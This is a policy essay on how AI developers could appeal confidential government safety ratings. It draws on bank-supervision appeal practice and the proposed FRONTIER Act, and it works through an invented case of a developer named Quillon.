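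*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a supervisor inside each developer with the power to stop large training runs, risky releases, and the use of AI agents outside a sealed test environment. The arrangement would begin with contracts and move to legislation later. The paper lists "a fast right of appeal" among the rules such a power would need, but leaves the details to the legislative stage.

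The most detailed rights are in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

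Those rights apply to emergency orders. The bill gives developers fewer rights over the verifier's assessment, the part that most resembles a rating. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. The summary doesn't mention any way to contest the verifier's assessment, so the developer might have to wait for an order and contest that.

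Critics of current US policy also want appeals. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the government should give public reasons for restricting frontier models and allow appeals. The liberal Center for American Progress argues that the government already effectively runs a licensing system, and cites the June 2026 export controls that removed public access to two Anthropic models.

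Nobody appears to have published a full appeal process for a confidential rating of an AI developer, so the suggestions below are inferences from how bank appeals have worked, except where they are credited to someone else.

### Reasons and evidence

A bank gets the reasons for its rating in the examination report, and it can dispute a draft before the report becomes final. Both practices would be easy to apply to ratings of AI developers and would cost little.

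An agency's reasons for a rating would matter even more to AI developers than to banks. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that finance and nuclear power have widely accepted measures of risk, while there is no agreed way to measure the safety of an AI model. Even banks don't always know which standard examiners applied. The OCC would require a bank to name that standard in its appeal, but it doesn't intend to turn away banks that don't know it. A developer would find it almost impossible to answer a letter that said only that its governance was "less than satisfactory". The letter should at least identify the records or tests the agency relied on, the version of the model it tested, and what the developer would have to do to earn a rating of 2.

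Banking's rules on access to evidence are harder to apply to AI. A bank can answer a criticism of a loan by producing the loan file, but a developer that disputes a test result needs to run the test again, which requires the questions, the model's answers and the scoring method. But if the agency hands over the questions, the developer can train its next model to pass them, which would make the test useless.

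The agency could let outside experts see everything if they agree not to share it with the developer, much as the EU does in cases about fines. It could also give the developer the old questions and repeat the test with new ones. Retesting is better where there's time, because it checks the result as well as the paperwork. If part of the evidence came from an employee who spoke in confidence, the developer should get the substance of the complaint but not the employee's name.

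The developer will have most of the evidence from the start. If it can produce documents for the first time on appeal, it has a reason to hold back anything awkward until it sees what the supervisors found. The FDIC's rule would therefore be worth keeping: a bank normally can't use evidence on appeal that it didn't show the Division Director.

### Finding reviewers for five firms

In 2024 about 1 percent of the institutions that the OCC supervised filed an appeal. If an AI agency rated five developers once a year and they appealed at the same rate, it would receive

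5 × 0.01 = 0.05 appeals a year,

or one every 20 years. There would be about a 60 percent chance of no appeals at all in the first decade.

The real number would probably be higher, because an appeal would cost very little compared with delaying a major model, and the agency might rate every important release. If five developers each made four such releases a year, the agency rated a tenth of them badly, and developers contested half of the bad ratings, there would be one appeal a year. At that rate, it would still take 63 years to match the 63 decisions that the FDIC's review committee issued between 1995 and 2012.

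*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the small number of developers as an advantage, because the government can track a few firms without a huge increase in staff. For an appeals body, the small number is mostly a problem, because full-time reviewers would have almost nothing to do and developers would have few past decisions to cite. It would make more sense for the agency to keep a list of reviewers it could call on when a case arrived.

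Finding impartial reviewers for the list would be difficult. A retired banker from Ohio can judge an Oregon bank's appeal without caring much who wins. But in an industry of five firms, someone who recently worked for one of them may hold its shares or have friends there, and may gain if a rival has to delay a model. Academic researchers may depend on the same firms for funding or access. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that people who can do this work have often worked for a developer or will later.

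The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have barred anyone who owned AI shares, or had worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, from senior posts at the agency it proposed. Mowshowitz worried that this was too strict, and it might exclude most people who understand the newest models. But not every member of a review panel needs to be an AI expert, because a disputed governance rating is often about who reported to whom or whether someone ignored a warning. A former judge or an aviation safety official could decide those questions, as long as one panelist could explain the technical evidence and the panel could order new tests.

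An AI agency with a separate team for each developer could also draw reviewers from its other teams, much as the Federal Reserve drew its first panels mostly from other Reserve Banks. This would work for disputes over facts, but it would work badly when a developer objected to an approach that the whole agency had adopted. In those cases, at least two of the three panelists should come from outside the agency.

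### How much weight to give the supervisors

Bank regulators have moved toward de novo review, which doesn't defer to the examiners' original judgment. There is still a fairly good argument for deference, since research has found that examiners' judgment predicts trouble better than the figures alone. The case for deferring to supervisors of AI developers is weaker because they would start without such a record, although so would the people reviewing their ratings.

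A review panel should decide afresh whether the supervisors got the facts right and followed their published standards. But for predictions, such as how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid, it could ask only whether the supervisors' view was reasonable. Two qualified people can disagree widely about such predictions, and substituting the panel's view wouldn't make the answer more accurate.

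The panel also needs a rule for deciding appeals when the evidence is evenly balanced. At the FDIC, the bank has the burden of proof, while under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would have it, although the consequences of a mistake could be much worse. Putting the burden on the Secretary makes sense for an order that shuts down a model, because the government should be able to explain why it acted. For ratings, the burden could depend on what the developer wants to do. The agency would have to justify a rating that required a new reporting line. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights, which would let anyone run it, would have to show that doing so was safe.

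A developer that repairs a model should be able to request a quick new rating through a separate procedure, without having to argue that the old rating was wrong. A bank has to wait until its next examination for its rating to reflect repairs, but a developer might retrain a model within weeks.

### Deadlines and releases that nobody can undo

Bank appeal deadlines are too long for AI developers. An FDIC appeal can take 210 days, while a provisional order and a final order under the FRONTIER Act would together last 135. An appeal that took 210 days would be decided long after both orders had expired, and by then the developer might also have replaced the model.

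The nearest banking precedent is the fast track for appeals by banks that are almost out of capital. The OCC has proposed a limit of 30 days for those appeals and is considering limits as short as 10. An AI panel could aim to decide within 10 days what should happen while the appeal is pending, and within 30 to 45 days whether the rating was right. Some disputes would need longer because the tests take time. Waccamaw Bank's capital disappeared while its appeals went on, which shows how a slower process can harm even a party that partly wins.

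The deadline for deciding an appeal matters less if the rating applies to the company rather than to one model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers as a whole instead of particular models or uses. A rating of a developer's governance fits that approach. Such a rating would affect the next model as well as the current one, so an appeal decision would still be useful after a release.

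Among review rights, stays are where AI differs most from banking. When a bank gets a stay, it usually puts off spending money or changing a procedure, and the agency can enforce the finding later if the bank loses. A developer that got a stay of a bad rating could release its model. It could later withdraw a model that ran only on its own computers, but it could not undo the harm people had already done with it, and if it had published the weights, nobody could get them back.

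Suppose that waiting 30 days for a decision would cost the developer and its customers $200 million, and that a dangerous release could do $10 billion of damage. Refusing a stay is worthwhile if the release would add more than

$200 million / $10 billion = 2 percent

to the chance of that damage. If the possible damage is $1 trillion, the figure falls to 0.02 percent. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, so in practice the result depends on who has to prove what.

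The OCC's proposed test for a stay is whether a bank would face immediate financial harm. An AI version should instead be based on whether the consequences of a stay could be reversed. A developer could then get a stay of a demand to reorganize its safety team or buy new monitoring software. It might get permission to keep serving existing customers, or to offer the new model to a few hundred of them under close monitoring. It wouldn't get a stay that let it publish the model's weights.

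Restrictions on a developer's internal use of a model need the same care. The LessWrong essay argues that the most serious future risks will probably come from companies using their best models internally for AI research. For example, a model could affect how the company trains its successor, and a panel that later upheld the restriction might be unable to tell what had changed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a way to protect developers without stays. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, but only an independent body could extend it. This would put the burden of persuasion on the supervisor, whereas a bank that wants a finding suspended bears that burden itself. If the supervisor acted too slowly, the stop would lapse, which is a real danger if it is short of staff. Still, this seems better than letting a developer release a disputed model during an appeal or letting a supervisor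 block it for months without review.

### Retaliation, secrecy and shareholders

Frontier developers are much richer than most banks that appeal and have better access to politicians, so they may be less afraid of their supervisors. But they would still have good reason to fear retaliation, because a team that supervised one company all year would have many chances to ask for more documents or test more strictly. There would be at most one appeal a year, so statistics would be even less useful for detecting retaliation than they are at the OCC.

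The OCC Ombudsman's routine calls to banks would be easy to copy. Rotating supervisors on a fixed schedule would also help, since a developer could get a new supervisor without accusing the old one of anything. According to the LessWrong essay, Wills has suggested rotating them at least every five years, mainly to stop them from becoming too friendly with the company. Wills also wants companies to wait several years before hiring their former supervisors. A developer can offer a supervisor far more than a government salary, and the prospect of such a job may affect ratings more often than grudges do.

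Banks learn from published appeal decisions with the names removed. With only five developers, removing names wouldn't conceal the company, because mentioning published weights, a spring release or a dispute with the board would identify it to everyone in the industry. The agency could immediately publish the rule it applied, then release the facts a year or two later, when the model was out of date.

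But the agency might not need to keep the ratings secret. Banks' ratings are secret mainly to prevent runs. A bad rating could drive away an AI developer's customers and hurt its revenue, but losing customers wouldn't make its models more dangerous. The evidence does need protection, because a description of a weakness could help an attacker. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the existence and outcome of important decisions and leave the evidence with the supervisor. Under that approach, the agency would publish a developer's grade and keep the report confidential.

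Publishing the grade would also avoid a problem with shareholders. Some frontier developers belong to listed companies, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic is preparing a public listing. Suppose a listed developer has told investors to expect a new model in June, and then gets a confidential rating that blocks its release. US securities law doesn't require a company to announce every important fact immediately, but it does prohibit misleading investors, which repeating the June date would do. If the developer announces a delay without explaining it, investors may guess the reason.

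Listed banks have a similar problem, but they can usually describe the underlying business facts without disclosing the rating. This is easier for a bank with thousands of loans than for a developer with one flagship model. If a government did keep AI ratings secret, the law should explicitly let developers disclose a rating's practical effects. It should also forbid executives to trade shares while they know about a rating that investors don't know about.

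### Going to court

Builders Bank spent almost four years in court without learning whether it deserved a 3 or a 4, partly because it was unclear whether a rating was a final decision. Congress could avoid this problem for AI ratings by specifying that a rating is final once it blocks a release or the internal appeal ends, and by naming the court that would hear challenges. The FRONTIER Act does name the courts for emergency orders. Challenges to those orders would go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit.

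The Administrative Procedure Act covers decisions by federal agencies, so a developer probably couldn't use it to challenge an assessment by a private verifier it had hired. If verifiers issued the ratings, the law would need to let developers appeal them to the agency before going to court.

Developers may also have a free speech argument that banks lack. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that if a state required approval before a film could be shown, it had to decide promptly, go quickly to court, and bear the burden of proof. If courts treated the release of a model as speech, they might demand similar safeguards. Courts haven't settled how far free speech law protects AI models, and a judge might treat a model more like a machine than a film. But a government that gave developers quick decisions and access to a court would be less vulnerable to this argument.

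Court review would mostly protect against bad faith and bad procedure. Judges are reluctant to replace examiners' judgment about a bank with their own, and they would probably be even more reluctant to decide that a model was safe.

### Nobody appeals a lenient rating

A developer will contest a rating that is too harsh but has no reason to contest one that is too lenient. Outsiders can't do so in the developer's place. The OCC's proposal, for example, generally doesn't allow members of the public to appeal a bank's rating, or one bank to appeal another's, and most of them wouldn't know the confidential rating.

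Banks have the same problem. Daniel Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, begins with the failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic in the spring of 2023, three of the four largest bank failures in US history. The agencies' internal appeals could have improved those banks' ratings but not downgraded them.

Appeals could make matters worse even if they reduce the number of errors. Suppose that out of 100 AI ratings, 10 are too harsh and 10 are too lenient. Appeals correct six of the harsh ones, but the panel also mistakenly raises two ratings that were right. That leaves four harsh errors and 12 lenient ones, so the total falls from 20 to 16. But if a lenient error does more than three times as much damage as a harsh one, the two new errors outweigh the six corrections.

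Mowshowitz objected that the 2024 model bill gave AI companies several chances, as criminal courts give defendants. Courts do this because the error they most want to avoid is convicting an innocent person, but Mowshowitz argued that with dangerous AI models, the worse error is to approve one by mistake. The *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* essay likewise treats leniency as the main danger, though it accepts that secrecy also makes it easier for supervisors to be too demanding.

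Taking away developers' appeals would not correct ratings that are too lenient. It would be better to give someone a reason to look for these errors, and there are at least four ways to do that.

One option is an automatic second review, in which a team that hadn't worked on a rating would check it before it cleared a release, ideally without knowing the grade. This would be very expensive for regulators that rate thousands of banks, but an AI agency might issue only 20 ratings a year. The reviewers on the appeals list could do the checks, which would also keep them in practice between appeals. However, they might come to share the supervisors' assumptions if they worked with them all the time.

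Random audits would cost less than checking every rating, but they work poorly when there are few ratings. If two of 20 ratings were too lenient and the agency audited four at random, it would have only a 37 percent chance of picking at least one of the lenient ones. The agency can afford to check all 20, so it has little reason to sample.

A public advocate would be an official with full access to the evidence and the right to appeal a lenient rating. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill included something close to this. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised it for giving a second official legal standing to object when the head of the agency wasn't cautious enough, but worried that confidentiality rules could stop that official. An advocate would argue against the developer before the panel and give it a reason to consider whether a rating was too lenient as well as too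 harsh. But an advocate who appealed every release would soon be ignored, so a limit of perhaps three appeals a year might help. The head of the agency shouldn't be able to fire the advocate for appealing.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to look for problems, but also a reason to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of, which could obscure the serious ones. And because each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, a verifier that wanted to keep its client would have a reason to be lenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund instead, so that no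 company pays its own supervisors.

A second review is probably the best place to start, because it covers every rating and doesn't depend on a complaint. An advocate becomes more useful as the consequences of a rating grow. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want supervisors to record their decisions not to act and have someone review them, which would give both the second team and the advocate a record to examine.

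### An invented governance rating under two designs

Quillon is an invented developer that plans to release a new model on 1 April. The model will run on Quillon's own computers, and each day of delay will cost the company $5 million. On 1 March its supervisors give it a 3 for governance, which blocks the release. They have three criticisms:

1. Quillon's head of safety reports to the executive in charge of products, who can overrule safety objections.
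2. Quillon tested an earlier version of the model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but didn't repeat the tests on the final version.
3. The company can't produce 11 days of records of what its internal AI agents did.

Quillon replies and immediately appeals. It says that its head of safety can go directly to the board and has done so once, that the final version is almost the same as the one it tested, and that it lost the records in a storage failure that engineers reported the same day.

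Under one design, the appeal goes to an ombudsman who works for the agency and has 30 days to decide whether the rating was reasonable. The ombudsman talks to both sides and accepts the explanation for the missing records. But the ombudsman can't run cyberattack tests, and the other two criticisms are enough to make a 3 reasonable, so the ombudsman upholds the rating on 31 March. The ombudsman also gets the two sides to agree that Quillon will change the reporting line and repeat the tests, and that the supervisors will re-rate it by 20 April.

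Under the other design, an outside panel has 45 days to decide the case afresh, and the agency has to justify its rating. One candidate for the panel steps aside because she owns shares in a rival of Quillon. The panel refuses to let Quillon release the model in the meantime, but orders new cyberattack tests within two weeks. It reads the board minutes, which confirm that the head of safety once took a dispute with the product executive to a higher authority and won. The panel decides on 15 April, and its decision depends on the test results.

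| | Internal ombudsman | Outside panel |
|---|---|---|
| The final version is no better at cyberattacks | Rating of 3 stands; release on 20 April after the agreed changes | Rating returns to 2; release on 16 April |
| The final version is much better at cyberattacks | Rating of 3 stands; the agreed tests reveal the problem by 20 April | Rating of 3 stands; the tests reveal the problem before 15 April |
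| The supervisors had given Quillon a 2 on the same facts | No appeal; release on 1 April without new tests | The same, unless an advocate can appeal |

If the model is no more dangerous than the earlier version, Quillon does better before the panel, but only by four days, or $20 million. It also clears its record, which could matter for its next model. The ombudsman's agreement produces nearly the same practical result with much less work, although it leaves a wrong rating in place. The agreement depends largely on the supervisors being willing to compromise. If they had refused, Quillon would have had a rating of 3, no tests, and no one else to appeal to.

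If the model is more dangerous, new tests would show it under either design. A panel that had only read the documents might have believed Quillon and restored the rating of 2. The power to order tests therefore matters more here than the panel's independence.

In the last case, neither appeal process helps unless someone other than Quillon can start it. An advocate could ask the panel to hold the release for ten days while Quillon repeated the tests, which could cost up to $50 million if the tests found no problem. A second review in March might have revealed the missing tests before the release date, without delaying the release.

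Quillon's case suggests letting an ombudsman try for an agreement during the first ten days, while the new tests are running, and then sending any remaining disputes to the panel. A bank often has to choose between a quick informal answer and an independent one, but an AI agency would have so few cases that it could offer both.

### How generous should the rights be?

The best argument for generous review rights is that a confidential rating gives a few officials great power over a few companies, with little outside scrutiny. Supervisors will make mistakes because the science is new. Some officials may also act in bad faith, and a judge has already found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in a dispute over military contracts. A wrong rating could keep a useful medical or security tool from the public for months and let a less careful rival take the lead. A developer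 that expects a fair hearing also has more reason to show supervisors its problems early, which matters because supervision depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

The best argument for narrow rights is that supervisors already tend to act too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor who expects months of argument with one of the richest companies in the world may give it a 2 instead of a harsher 3 because the 2 is easier to defend. Unlike a small bank, a developer has the money to contest every unfavorable finding, which could take up all of the agency staff's time. And if a review panel wrongly cleared a dangerous model, it might not be able to correct the mistake in time.

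These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Those for generous rights are mostly about reasons, evidence, speed and an independent decision, while those for narrow rights are mostly about what a developer may do before the decision and how often it may appeal. A developer could get a full hearing within weeks and still have to keep its model off the market until then. It could be allowed one appeal for each rating, with a second only if it had new test results.

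The two sides conflict when the panel has heard all the evidence and still can't tell whether the model is safe. Favoring the developer in these cases will eventually let a dangerous model through, while favoring the supervisor will block some safe ones. If the developer can withdraw the model after release, it should probably get the benefit of the doubt, with close monitoring. If it wants to publish the weights, it should have to wait, because published weights can't be withdrawn.
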